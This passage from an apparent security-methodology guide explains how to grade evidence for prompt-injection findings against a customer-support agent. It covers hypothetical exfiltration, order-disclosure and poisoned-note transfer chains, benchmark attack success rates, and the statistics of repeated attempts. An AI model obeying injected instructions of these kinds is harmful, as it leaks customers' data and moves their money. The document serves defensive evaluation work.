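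*AgentStripes*, by Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Bengaluru company Algen.AI, contains the closest published scale for individual agents. It grades the evidence that an agent's safeguards exist and work. The lowest level means that nobody could assess the safeguard. Above it come documentation, code or configuration, the developer's own test runs, a published test suite that anyone can re-run, tests in the assessor's sandbox, and tests by a third party independent of both developer and assessor. The paper rates the quality of the safeguard separately, so a strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation gets the top quality rating but a low evidence level. The six grades for findings likewise keep evidence separate from severity.

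Naik and colleagues' ladder does not transfer directly to attacks, because it requires a safeguard to pass every repetition of every test, while an attack needs to work only once. The testers in finding B proved that the attack can work even though it failed in 47 of 50 runs.

Nobody has validated the levels that Naik and colleagues assign. They applied their model to 30 public agents, using language models as judges. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 agents kept their level, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. Human reviewers who read different files could easily disagree in the same way, so a grade should include a note of what the reviewer examined. The six grades have not been validated either, and nobody has measured how often two reviewers agree on them.

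### What a dangerous combination of properties shows

Finding A is based on the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and external communication. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that has all three into handing over data. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The list is a good reason to take the pattern seriously, but it includes only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how many agents with the same three properties resisted or how many attempts each success took. Willison claims only that an attack has a "very good chance" of working on a given occasion.

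Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to two of three similar properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes as well as messages. The support agent would have it even without outgoing mail, because it can pay refunds.

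Meta counts properties per session, and a session ends when the agent starts again with an empty context. From the list of tools alone, a reviewer can confirm that the agent has all three properties, but not that it has them all in the same session. An agent might read strangers' mail in one session and customer records in another. The support agent's traces show mail text and customer records in the same context, and its mail tool accepts any address. Together, these facts complete the path and put finding A at grade 2.

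It is still unknown whether the model would follow an instruction to send a record to an outsider, how often it would, and what wording an attacker would need. An agent that complies with the rule can also fail. Meta gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it, and adds that the rule does not address excessive privileges, the weakness in finding C.

Reviewers can often recommend a fix without settling the open questions. Willison reports that vendors usually responded to these attacks by closing the route by which data could leave. For finding A, the support agent's mail tool could refuse any address other than the one on the customer's order, which would close the route whether or not the attack would have worked. This restriction would not fix finding B if the attacker is also a customer, because the agent would be replying to a permitted address. To fix that case,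 the order lookup would have to return only the sender's own orders.

### Grading the support agent's findings

| Finding | Grade | Reason | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: records sent to an outsider | 2 | Traces and tool settings confirm the path, but nobody has tried the attack | A test email that makes the copy mail a record to a third party |
| B: another customer's order disclosed | 4 | The whole attack worked in three runs on a test copy | A sign in the live logs that an attacker has done it |
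| C: credential allows writing | 1 | The permission exists, but nobody has found a way for an outsider to use it | A tool through which the model could change a record |
| D: poisoned note leads to bank transfers | 0 | Nobody has checked or tried any step | Confirmation that the finance team's agent can read the support agent's notes |
| F: refund limit only in the instructions | 1 | The code contains no limit, and both attempts to exceed it failed | Confirmation that the payment service would accept a larger refund |

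Finding E is missing from the table because the reviewers have evidence against it.

A test should raise a finding's grade only if the testers were trying to cause the harm that finding describes. The result for finding B therefore should not raise finding A to grade 3, even though the test email made the same agent follow a stranger's instruction and disclose a record, and finding A depends on much the same behaviour. That agent refused both requests for a larger refund in finding F, so success in one test should not automatically count as evidence for another finding. The result for B still belongs in the notes on A, and it is a good reason to test A soon.

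Finding F stays at grade 1 because the model refused before any oversized refund reached the payment service. The reviewers know that the agent's code sets no refund limit, but they have not traced a refund of, say, 150 euros to the point of payment. Naik and colleagues similarly give at most 1 out of 3 to a safeguard that exists only as a rule in the agent's prompt, however firmly the developer has phrased it.

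### Evidence against a finding

Finding E claims that the library has an exploitable flaw and that an attacker can reach it through the support agent. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong, though the reviewers have not run the public exploit. The attack is blocked, however, because it needs a call to the vulnerable function and there is no such call. Finding E should therefore have no grade and a note that the evidence contradicts it for the current version.

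Grade 0 would be wrong, because it means nobody has looked. Naik and colleagues similarly distinguish safeguards that the evidence shows to be missing from those they could not assess. Software suppliers can also report this kind of result through the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a format for stating whether a known flaw affects a product. One of its standard reasons for calling a product unaffected is that the vulnerable code is not in the execution path.

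*The Agent in the Middle* (2026) examines which flaws in web software remain exploitable when an attacker has to go through an agent. The researchers started with 44 vulnerabilities they had exploited directly, then adapted the requests to pass through an agent while keeping each attack's objective. A real flaw in an application can still be out of reach if the agent changes or declines the request.

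Reviewers need to check both claims that a flaw is reachable and claims that it is not. A scanner can report a path that does not exist. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a short program from an OWASP benchmark. The program stores a visitor's text in a table under one key, then retrieves a harmless fixed value stored under another key and uses it in a system command. Two widely used scanners warn that the visitor could control the command. They detect that untrusted text enters the table and that something from the table reaches the command, but they do not track the keys.

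When Xiong and Zhang ran four scanners on the benchmark, at least one of them flagged over 92 per cent of the harmless cases. Language-model agents that reviewed the warnings reduced this to 6.3 per cent in the best configuration. OWASP built the benchmark to challenge scanners, so the rate in ordinary code may be quite different. A scanner's warning should still not receive grade 2 until someone has confirmed that the attacker's text survives the whole route. The agents that dismissed warnings most aggressively also dismissed some real vulnerabilities, so a model's opinion that a finding is a false alarm is only weak evidence against it.

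*QRS* (Tsigkourakos and Patsakis, 2026) sets stricter requirements for its reviewing model. To classify a flaw in a Python package as real, the model must report at least 90 per cent confidence, list the attack's prerequisites and write a minimal exploit. Less certain cases go to manual review, and human experts make the final decision on every report. These requirements make the model explain how an attack would work, which a confidence percentage alone would not. A finding would still remain at grade 2 if nobody had run the exploit.

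A search can also miss a path to the vulnerable function. Even if the support agent's own code never calls the function, another library or a plug-in loaded at run time might. The reviewers of finding E should also search the other libraries and log calls to the function on the test copy. For an agent with a command line, even a complete search of its code would not rule out a call, because the model could write a new program that calls the function.

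Failed attacks are usually weaker evidence against a finding than the absence of a condition the attack needs. To accept that an agent resists injected instructions, Naik and colleagues require at least twenty attack cases that the developer has not seen, each repeated at least five times. The agent fails if it takes a harmful action in any of these runs, which number at least a hundred. The two failed attempts in finding F fall far short of this standard, but they are still worth recording. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which describes a system that automatically searches for weaknesses in agents, has a convenient format for this. Each entry contains a claim, the condition that makes it possible, an observation that would refute it, and counts of the results for and against it. The entry for finding F would list no results for the claim and two against it.

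### Lessons from intelligence work and medicine

The Admiralty code, which NATO intelligence services use, gives every report a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. The two ratings can differ, as when a usually reliable informant passes on an improbable rumour. An F or a 6 means that the analyst cannot judge, which is different from a poor rating.

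It is useful to rate the source and the evidence separately in a security review too. A respected researcher's guess about the support agent is still a conjecture, and an anonymous tip that the reviewers reproduce on a test copy reaches grade 4. But the reliability of the source matters less in security than in intelligence work, because reviewers can often repeat a test themselves, while an intelligence analyst cannot repeat a conversation that an informant claims to have overheard.

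Medical researchers use the GRADE system to rate how certain they are about the effect of a treatment. Randomised trials start at high certainty and observational studies at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for several reasons, including indirectness (for example, the trial tested younger patients than those the doctor wants to treat), imprecision (the trial was too small to estimate the effect closely) and bias (the way researchers ran the study could have distorted the result).

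All three problems occur in agent testing. A test copy may differ from the live agent, five runs may be too few to reveal a rare failure, and a company that sells a defence may choose attacks that its defence stops. However, GRADE is usually used to rate evidence for an average effect across many patients, whereas a finding is a claim that at least one attack can succeed. A success rate of 3 in 50 may make a drug of little use but be enough for an attacker. Unlike diseases, attackers also study reports of how a defence was tested and look for ways around it.

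Under GRADE, reviewers lower the rating itself when they find such problems. For agent findings, it is better to leave the grade unchanged and note the problems beside it. If reviewers lowered finding B from 4 to 2 because the test copy was crude, it would look the same as finding A, which nobody has tested.

### Four qualities to note beside a grade

Two findings at the same grade can still differ in how closely the evidence matches the live deployment, whether others can reproduce it, how old it is and how independent its source is.

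How closely a test copy matches the live agent depends on details that are easy to overlook. In *The Agent in the Middle*, the test software approves every action the agent asks to take. This is reasonable because the attacker in that test is the agent's own user, who would approve the actions anyway. The same setting would exaggerate the danger to an agent that, in live use, asks an employee for approval before acting on a stranger's email. Reviewers should therefore note where the copy's tools, data, instructions and approvals differ from those of the live agent.

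A result is reproducible if another tester can get a similar one from the record, which must include the agent's version and settings and the exact input. Because individual runs will differ, a similar result means a similar success rate.

Reviewers can easily overestimate how independent their sources are. Five articles about a flaw may all repeat one advisory, so Matsuoka does not raise the level of an event because of second-hand reports. Naik and colleagues require a tester independent of both the developer and the assessor for their highest level of evidence. If a language model supplies the answers during the test, it must also come from a different provider than the agent's own model. For the support agent, a repeat of the test in finding B by someone outside the original review team would strengthen the evidence, but a second colleague's screenshot of the first test would not.

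The age of evidence matters mainly relative to the system's last change. Naik and colleagues let every result lapse with a new release, and results from test runs also lapse when the model behind the agent changes. They reassess anything older than twelve months. These rules are cautious for safeguards, because a safeguard gets no credit once its proof expires, but they would be reckless for attacks. An attack that worked last month would disappear from the list whenever the supplier updated the model. Finding B should keep grade 4 after such an update, with the date and version of the test and a note that the test needs repeating. The path will probably still exist, because a new model does not change what the tools allow. The permission in finding C does not depend on the model, so its evidence stays valid until someone changes the credential.

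### Harms that are dangerous to test

Grades of this kind may seem to favour minor harms. Testers can freely try to extract an invented customer's order, but no company will let them check whether an agent can really empty the company's bank account. The finding about the order could then reach grade 4 while the finding about the bank account stays near the lowest grade.

The reviewers could safely check whether the finance team's agent reads the support agent's notes and whether it can order transfers without approval, so the danger of testing does not explain why finding D has grade 0. If both were true, the path would be complete and D would reach grade 2 before anyone had run a test.

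Test copies make many dangerous actions safe to try. To test whether an agent confines the programs it writes, Naik and colleagues run at least ten that try to read secrets, write files where they shouldn't or open network connections. The assessor runs them in a separate environment with synthetic systems, so a failure harms nobody. For finding D, the stand-in for the bank could accept the transfer order and discard it. It is already known what a real bank does with a valid order, so this test, though expensive, could count as grade 4 without moving real money.

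Testers cannot fully demonstrate some harms. If an agent adjusts valves in a chemical plant, they can show that it would send a harmful command to a simulator, but the simulator may not reproduce every mechanical safeguard in the plant, so the finding may have to stay at grade 3. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a randomised trial would be unethical. Under GRADE, reviewers can raise their certainty in observational studies if the effect is very large. An engineer's analysis of the valves could also make a strong case for action, but it would not change the finding's grade.

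The objection is valid for one common use of such scales. A company that fixed only findings at grade 4 or above might never fix the valve problem, and would tend to fix whatever was easiest to test. Reviewers can make this less likely by recording why a grade is low, since "nobody has tried" and "too dangerous to try" call for different responses. But they should not raise a grade because a test would be dangerous, or the most alarming untested findings would appear to have the best evidence.

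## How many test runs show that an attack works

Finding B has evidence grade 4 because a test email made a copy of the support agent disclose another customer's order in 3 of 50 runs. One success would have been enough for that grade. A failed attempt shows only that the attack does not work every time, because the same agent can refuse an instruction in one run and follow it in the next.

Testers need to check what caused a success. If the support agent sometimes sends the wrong order to customers who ask innocent questions, the hostile instruction in the test email may not have caused the three disclosures. Running the same email 50 times without the instruction would help settle this. If the agent still disclosed orders, the company would have a different and probably worse problem, because orders could be disclosed without an attacker.

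### What 3 successes in 50 runs show

The attack in finding B succeeded in 3 of 50 runs, or 6 per cent, but 50 runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.3 to 16.5 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower limit, the chance of three or more successes would be only 2.5 per cent, as would the chance of three or fewer if it were at the upper limit.

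An attacker can send the email more than once. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one attempt does not affect the next. At a rate of 6 per cent, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 95 per cent

The attack failed in 47 of 50 test runs, which is reassuring only if an attacker gets a single try. If each email has a 1.3 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sends 50 has a nearly even chance of at least one success. At 16.5 per cent, at least one success is almost certain. The test results are consistent with both rates, and either is bad for the company because sending 50 emails costs almost nothing.

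### When repeated attempts are not independent

The 95 per cent figure assumes that attempts are independent, which in practice they often are not. Suppose the test email works in 60 per cent of runs for the one customer in ten who has a certain kind of order, and never works for anyone else. The average rate is still 6 per cent. An attacker who wants any order and tries a different customer each time still has a 95 per cent chance of getting one within 50 tries. An attacker who wants a particular customer's order will almost certainly get it within 50 tries if that customer is in the vulnerable tenth, and will never get it otherwise, so the chance for a customer picked at random is about 10 per cent.

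The live system may also change in response to the attack. An employee may notice the strange emails and block the sender, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. The support agent keeps notes, so an early attempt could leave text that makes later ones easier or harder. An attacker who sees the agent's replies can also revise the email, and later versions may work better than the one the testers measured.

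The confidence interval has the same weakness. If the testers used only two invented customers, with 25 runs each, and all three successes involved the same customer, the interval is too narrow for conclusions about other customers. Spreading the runs over many customers and orders would make the estimate more useful.

### What failed attempts leave open

When every run fails, testers can still calculate an upper bound on the attack's success rate. The usual one-sided 95 per cent bound is the success rate at which all the runs would fail only 5 per cent of the time. After 50 failures, the bound is about 5.8 per cent. After two failures, as in the attempts to exceed the refund limit in finding F, it is about 78 per cent, so those attempts rule out only very high success rates.

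The last column of the table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 50 independent attempts if the true success rate is at the upper bound.

| Runs, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | over 99% |
| 5 | 45% | over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | over 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |

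An attack that fails 300 times in a row could still have a 39 per cent chance of working at least once in 50 tries. To lower that figure to 5 per cent, the testers would need about 2,900 runs without a success, and it would be cheaper to set a refund limit in code.

Naik and colleagues require at least twenty attack cases, with five runs each, before accepting that an agent resists injection. If every attack fails in all hundred runs, the upper bound on the average success rate is 3 per cent. The bound for any single case is 45 per cent, because each case has only five runs.

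All these bounds cover only the attacks that the testers tried. If they run one email fifty times, they get a sample of how the agent responds to that email, and more runs would reduce the uncertainty only about that email. The bounds can't be extended to all the emails an attacker could write, because nobody knows how to draw a sample of those.

### How benchmarks began to measure injection

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against prompt injection in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank. It combines 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. After each run, a program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the attacker's goal has been met. A language model doing this check might be fooled by the same injected instruction that fooled the agent.

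The attacks succeeded on average in fewer than 25 per cent of cases against the best agents of the time, but results varied widely. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 92 per cent of the time in the Slack workspace, where attackers controlled much of the text that the agent read. One attack on the travel agent, which required two unrelated harmful actions, never succeeded. The model often carried out only one of the actions, which counted as a failed attack.

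In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published experiments that used AgentDojo. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the most resistant models available. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. Staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on some of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81 per cent of the time. The 11 per cent was a fair measurement of the older attack, but a confidence interval around it would not have shown how often a new attack could work.

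CAISI also measured how repeated attempts affect an attack's success rate. Across five harmful tasks, the average rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent when staff made 25 attempts at each attack. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's files, and their success rates differed widely. CAISI warned against dismissing a task such as data theft because its rate is low, since a single success could do serious damage.

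### Fixed test sets and persistent attackers

A fixed set of attacks understates what a persistent attacker can do, because the attacker can keep changing approach until something works. Developers also learn to resist the attacks in the set. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models do so well on commonly used robustness evaluations that the tests no longer distinguish between them.

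Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested agents that they had trained to resist injection. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), off-the-shelf attacks succeeded on less than half a per cent of attempts, on average, but attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 per cent of 40 selected tasks. The researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected model, so the selection accounts for some of the difference.

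Their work also shows why a large number of successful attacks can mean less than it seems to. One automated tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282, but a model trained on the larger collection did worse against unfamiliar attacks. These attacks hijacked it in as many as 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the one trained on the smaller collection. The researchers think both tools mostly reworded a few tricks. Reviewers face the same risk when they count attempts. Fifty rewordings of one email may all fail for the same reason, in which case they reveal little more about other attacks than a single email would.

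### Results from 2026

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to find prompt injections that work against current models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

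The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in another Gray Swan test, a single "very strong" attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, more than nine times the rate in the competition. The two tests used different scenarios and settings, so several things could explain the gap. One likely reason is that the competition counted every attempt, including clumsy ones, while the other test used only strong attacks. A success rate depends on both the model and the attacks, and can change a great deal when either changes.

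Developers now publish some of these figures in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how the company tested them. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, uses a benchmark that grew out of the competition. It contains 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they had worked on several models. An attacker had a 0.2 per cent chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0 per cent chance within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 per cent. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, testing its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some.

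Gray Swan has since begun to publish its own results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, gave rates of compromise within 15 attacks that ranged from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Argon's rate is not directly comparable with the one for Opus 5 in Anthropic's card, because Gray Swan's list of changes refers to version 2.0 of its injection benchmark, while the card used the version from early 2026.

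### One attempt compared with many

Several sources give attack success rates for both single and repeated attempts. VentureBeat's figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and are for the model in a graphical interface without safeguards. The last column of the table shows what the success rate over repeated attempts would be, given the single-attempt rate, if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

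| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

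Repetition helps attackers a great deal in every row. Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate of 4.7 per cent badly understates what a patient attacker could achieve. But repetition helps less than the formula predicts, most clearly after many attempts. This is probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others, so further attempts are often wasted on the hard ones.

The Opus 5 system card reports an extreme case of uneven vulnerability across scenarios. Anthropic had an automated attacker make 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. With extended reasoning on and no safeguards, 0.54 per cent of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, which is about 15. All of them were in one scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one success. The average describes no scenario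 well, because the success rate was about 7.5 per cent in the vulnerable scenario and zero in the other 13.

Both ways of counting are useful to a reviewer. The share of attempts that succeed indicates how much effort an attack takes, and the share of scenarios with at least one success shows how much of the system is exposed. In the coding tests for Opus 5, 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded, but 13 of 40 scenarios had at least one success. Someone who read only the first figure would think the model was close to immune.

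A result of zero needs the same care. In browser tests, red-teamers' attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Each scenario had ten attempts, but attempts in the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes, so counting scenarios is safer. No successes in 129 scenarios gives an upper bound of 2.3 per cent on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds, and only for scenarios and attacks like those in the test. This is still a very good result, since without safeguards attacks succeeded in 3.7 per cent of attempts and in 11 of the 129 scenarios. It supports using the safeguards, but it does not show that browser agents are safe from attacks nobody has tried.

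### What a benchmark rate can tell a reviewer

Suppose the support agent ran on a model with a published rate of 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. That figure would not be a reason to dismiss the 6 per cent in finding B as bad luck, because the benchmark did not test this agent. The reviewers measured 6 per cent on a copy of the agent itself, with its tools, instructions and mail.

Attack success rates for a single model vary widely from one use to another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45 per cent of attempts in Anthropic's coding tests and in 29.7 per cent of attempts in a browser without safeguards. Rates also depend on the scenarios chosen. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) reports that all eight leading models tested failed in most of 147 simulated business scenarios. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, but their result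 at least shows that a different test set can raise the failure rate from a small percentage to more than half.

The rules of a test can make its success rate overstate or understate the real danger. Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger who writes to the support agent knows neither its notes nor the names of its tools, so the competition may overstate the danger from strangers. But most attacks counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. This requirement makes no sense for finding B, because the reply to the attacker is itself the disclosure, and applying it would leave out some real harm.

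Benchmarks are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, for instance when a company chooses a supplier. Reviewers can also use them to judge what to expect from existing attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. If finding B's email works on a robust model, the company should expect switching to a weaker one to increase the risk.

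In finding A, an email would make the agent send customer records to an outsider. At least one attack succeeded against every model in the competition, so there is good reason to expect that some wording of this email would work. The competition results cannot show which wording would work or how often.

### What to fix before the first run

Testers should decide what counts as success before they start. For finding B, success could mean that a reply contains any detail from an order belonging to someone other than the sender. If each invented order includes a unique code, a program can search the outgoing mail for it without anyone having to judge the replies. For finding A, success should mean that the record reaches an outside address. If the agent looks up the record and then stops, the run is a failure, but testers should note it separately because it shows that part of the attack works.

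They should also check that the agent is able to do the harmful thing. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a control for this in *AgentDojo*, in which the agent receives the attacker's goal as an ordinary request from its user. If the test copy of the support agent could not pay 150 euros even when its operator asked, perhaps because the simulated payment service was broken, a failed attack on the refund limit would not be evidence that the model resisted it.

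The model's exact version and settings need to stay the same throughout the test runs. Turning on extended reasoning, an option in many models, can raise or lower the success rate. In Anthropic's coding tests without safeguards, it lowered the success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44 to 7.03 per cent of attempts, but in browser tests it raised the rate from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent. Temperature, which controls randomness, also affects results. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), a comparison of 13 models, uses a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick the most likely next token and so removes most of the variation between runs. That suits a comparison between models, but the support agent's testers should use the live agent's temperature, or they may never see a failure that occurs in 6 per cent of real runs.

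The tools, instructions and safeguards should match the live agent and stay fixed throughout the test. If someone adds an address check to the mail tool after run 30 of 50, the testers have 30 runs of one system and 20 of another, and should not report a single rate out of 50.

Testers should set the number of runs in advance, using the table of upper bounds to judge how informative a clean result would be. Stopping at the first success is enough to prove that an attack can work, but it inflates the measured success rate. If the true rate is 6 per cent and testers always stop at the first success, the rates they report will average about 18 per cent.

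Trying many emails and reporting the best one has a similar effect. Suppose the testers try 20 different emails, 50 times each, and every one has a true success rate of 2 per cent. There is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one will succeed three or more times and appear to have a rate of 6 per cent or higher. If the email in finding B was the best of several, the testers should run it another 50 times and use only the new runs to estimate its rate. The original three successes would still prove that the attack can work.

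## Attack chains and the weight of untested steps

An attack chain is a sequence of steps, or links, each of which must succeed for the claimed harm to occur. Finding D is the longest chain in the support agent's review:

1. A stranger's email makes the support agent save a hostile instruction in its notes.
2. The finance team's agent reads the note.
3. That agent treats the note as an instruction.
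4. It orders a transfer to the attacker's account.
5. The transfer goes out before anyone stops it.

Real attacks can have this many steps. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes seven stages that a prompt injection attack may pass through. The attack enters the model's context through hostile text, gets past the model's refusals, finds what the agent can reach, persists in its memory, receives further commands from the attacker, spreads to other systems and finally does its harm. The paper reviews 36 prominent studies and incidents. Its abstract reports at least 21 attacks that went through four or more stages, while its introduction reports at least 15. Either count shows that long chains can work, but neither indicates how often a chain that a reviewer has imagined would work, because the cases reviewed were already prominent.

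### Why a detailed story seems likely

Adding a step to a story can never make it more probable, because the whole story happens only when every part of it does. People often judge otherwise, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test in which 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85 per cent chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

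Security scenarios mislead more often by supplying a cause than by relying on resemblance, as Linda's description does. Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of adding a cause too. They asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year, and the average estimate was 2.2 per cent. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood, and their average was 3.1 per cent. Professional forecasters made the same mistake when they put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14 per cent, but at 0.47 per cent when the question added a Russian invasion of Poland.

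The poisoned note in finding D has the same effect as the earthquake. A reviewer who doubts that a stranger could make the finance team's agent send money may find it much easier to believe after reading about the note. The story is useful because it suggests something to check, but it covers only one of the ways the money could be lost, so it must be less likely than the money being lost in any way at all.

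Expertise gives little protection against judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. When Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability, an average of 91 per cent ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. The researchers designed their problems to provoke this error, so the figure does not measure how often security reviewers make it.

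People judge combined conditions more accurately when they count cases than when they estimate percentages. In a question about a health survey, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. The share who made this error dropped to 25 per cent when the question asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11 per cent when students first estimated the number of men over 55. A reviewer can use the same method by imagining 100 attempts at the attack chain in finding D and estimating how many would get past each link.

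### Multiplying the links in finding D

Suppose each of the five links has a 50 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The probability that the whole chain works is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5^5 ≈ 3 per cent

If each of the five links in a chain has an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole attack has a 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, chance of success. Of 100 attempts, 80 would get past the first link, 64 past the second, 51 past the third, 41 past the fourth and 33 past the last. A reviewer could reasonably call every step likely even though the full attack would fail about two times out of three.

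Nobody has measured any of these links, so one reviewer could defend 50 per cent for each and another 80, and their answers would differ by a factor of ten. The number of links is also partly the reviewer's choice. Brodt and colleagues point out that attackers can skip or merge the stages in their own model. If a reviewer treated links 3 and 4 as a single step with a 50 per cent chance, the result would double to about 6 per cent. The calculation can temper the confidence of someone who finds the story convincing, but its result depends too much on these choices to be reported as the probability of an attack.

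The 50 per cent also means different things for different links. Links 1 and 3 depend on how a model responds, which can vary, so an attacker who fails can try again. Link 2 depends on whether the finance agent has permission to access the notes, which is the same on every attempt, so sending more emails doesn't improve the attacker's chances. For that link, 50 per cent only means that the reviewers don't know what the permissions are. Reading them would replace the guess with 0 or 100 per cent.

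### When links succeed or fail together

Multiplying the separate probabilities is correct only if the links are independent. If every link would work in 80 of 100 attempts, the same 20 attempts might fail at every link, in which case the other 80 would complete the chain. Or each link might fail in a different 20, and then all 100 attempts would fail somewhere. The probability of the whole chain can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent. For any five links with probabilities p₁ to p₅, the limits are

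p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ − 4 ≤ P(all five work) ≤ the smallest of the five

with a floor of zero if the left side is negative. The floor is informative only when every link is close to certain. At 95 per cent each, the chain must work at least 75 per cent of the time. The ceiling is informative much more often, because a single weak link is enough to lower it.

In attacks on agents, links tend to succeed together if the same model makes several of the decisions. Links 1, 3 and 4 of finding D all require a model to be misled, and both agents may run on the same one. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker has found a style of writing that this model tends to obey. If so, each of the three links works 90 per cent of the time, and if not, 10 per cent. Each link then has an average success rate of 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5 per cent for all three. The true figure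 is

0.5 × 0.9^3 + 0.5 × 0.1^3 ≈ 36.5 per cent

If the other two links stay at 50 per cent each, the whole chain has a 9 per cent chance of working, about three times the 3 per cent that simple multiplication gives. A team that relied on the lower figure would be counting the same defence three times.

Success at one step of an attack can also make success at another less likely. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) analysed 461,640 attacks on an email assistant, submitted to a public challenge run by Microsoft. For an attack to succeed fully, the assistant had to retrieve the hostile email, fail to detect the attack, call a tool, and send the right content to the right address. About 50 per cent of submissions evaded detection and about 10 per cent triggered the tool. If these were independent, about 5 per cent would have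 done both, but only 1.7 per cent did so after being retrieved. A likely reason is that text blunt enough to make the model act is also easier to detect.

There is a way to multiply that remains correct in both situations, which is to estimate each link's chance given that the earlier links have worked. The results from the challenge can be arranged like this:

| Link | Share of the attacks that got this far |
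|---|---|
| The assistant retrieves the email | 98% |
| The email gets past the defences | 49% |
| The assistant calls the tool | 3.5% |
| The address and content are both right | 42% |

The product is 0.72 per cent, the share of submissions that Hashmi and colleagues report as full successes. The table also shows that most attacks that beat the defences failed to make the assistant act, while those that did make it act had a good chance of finishing.

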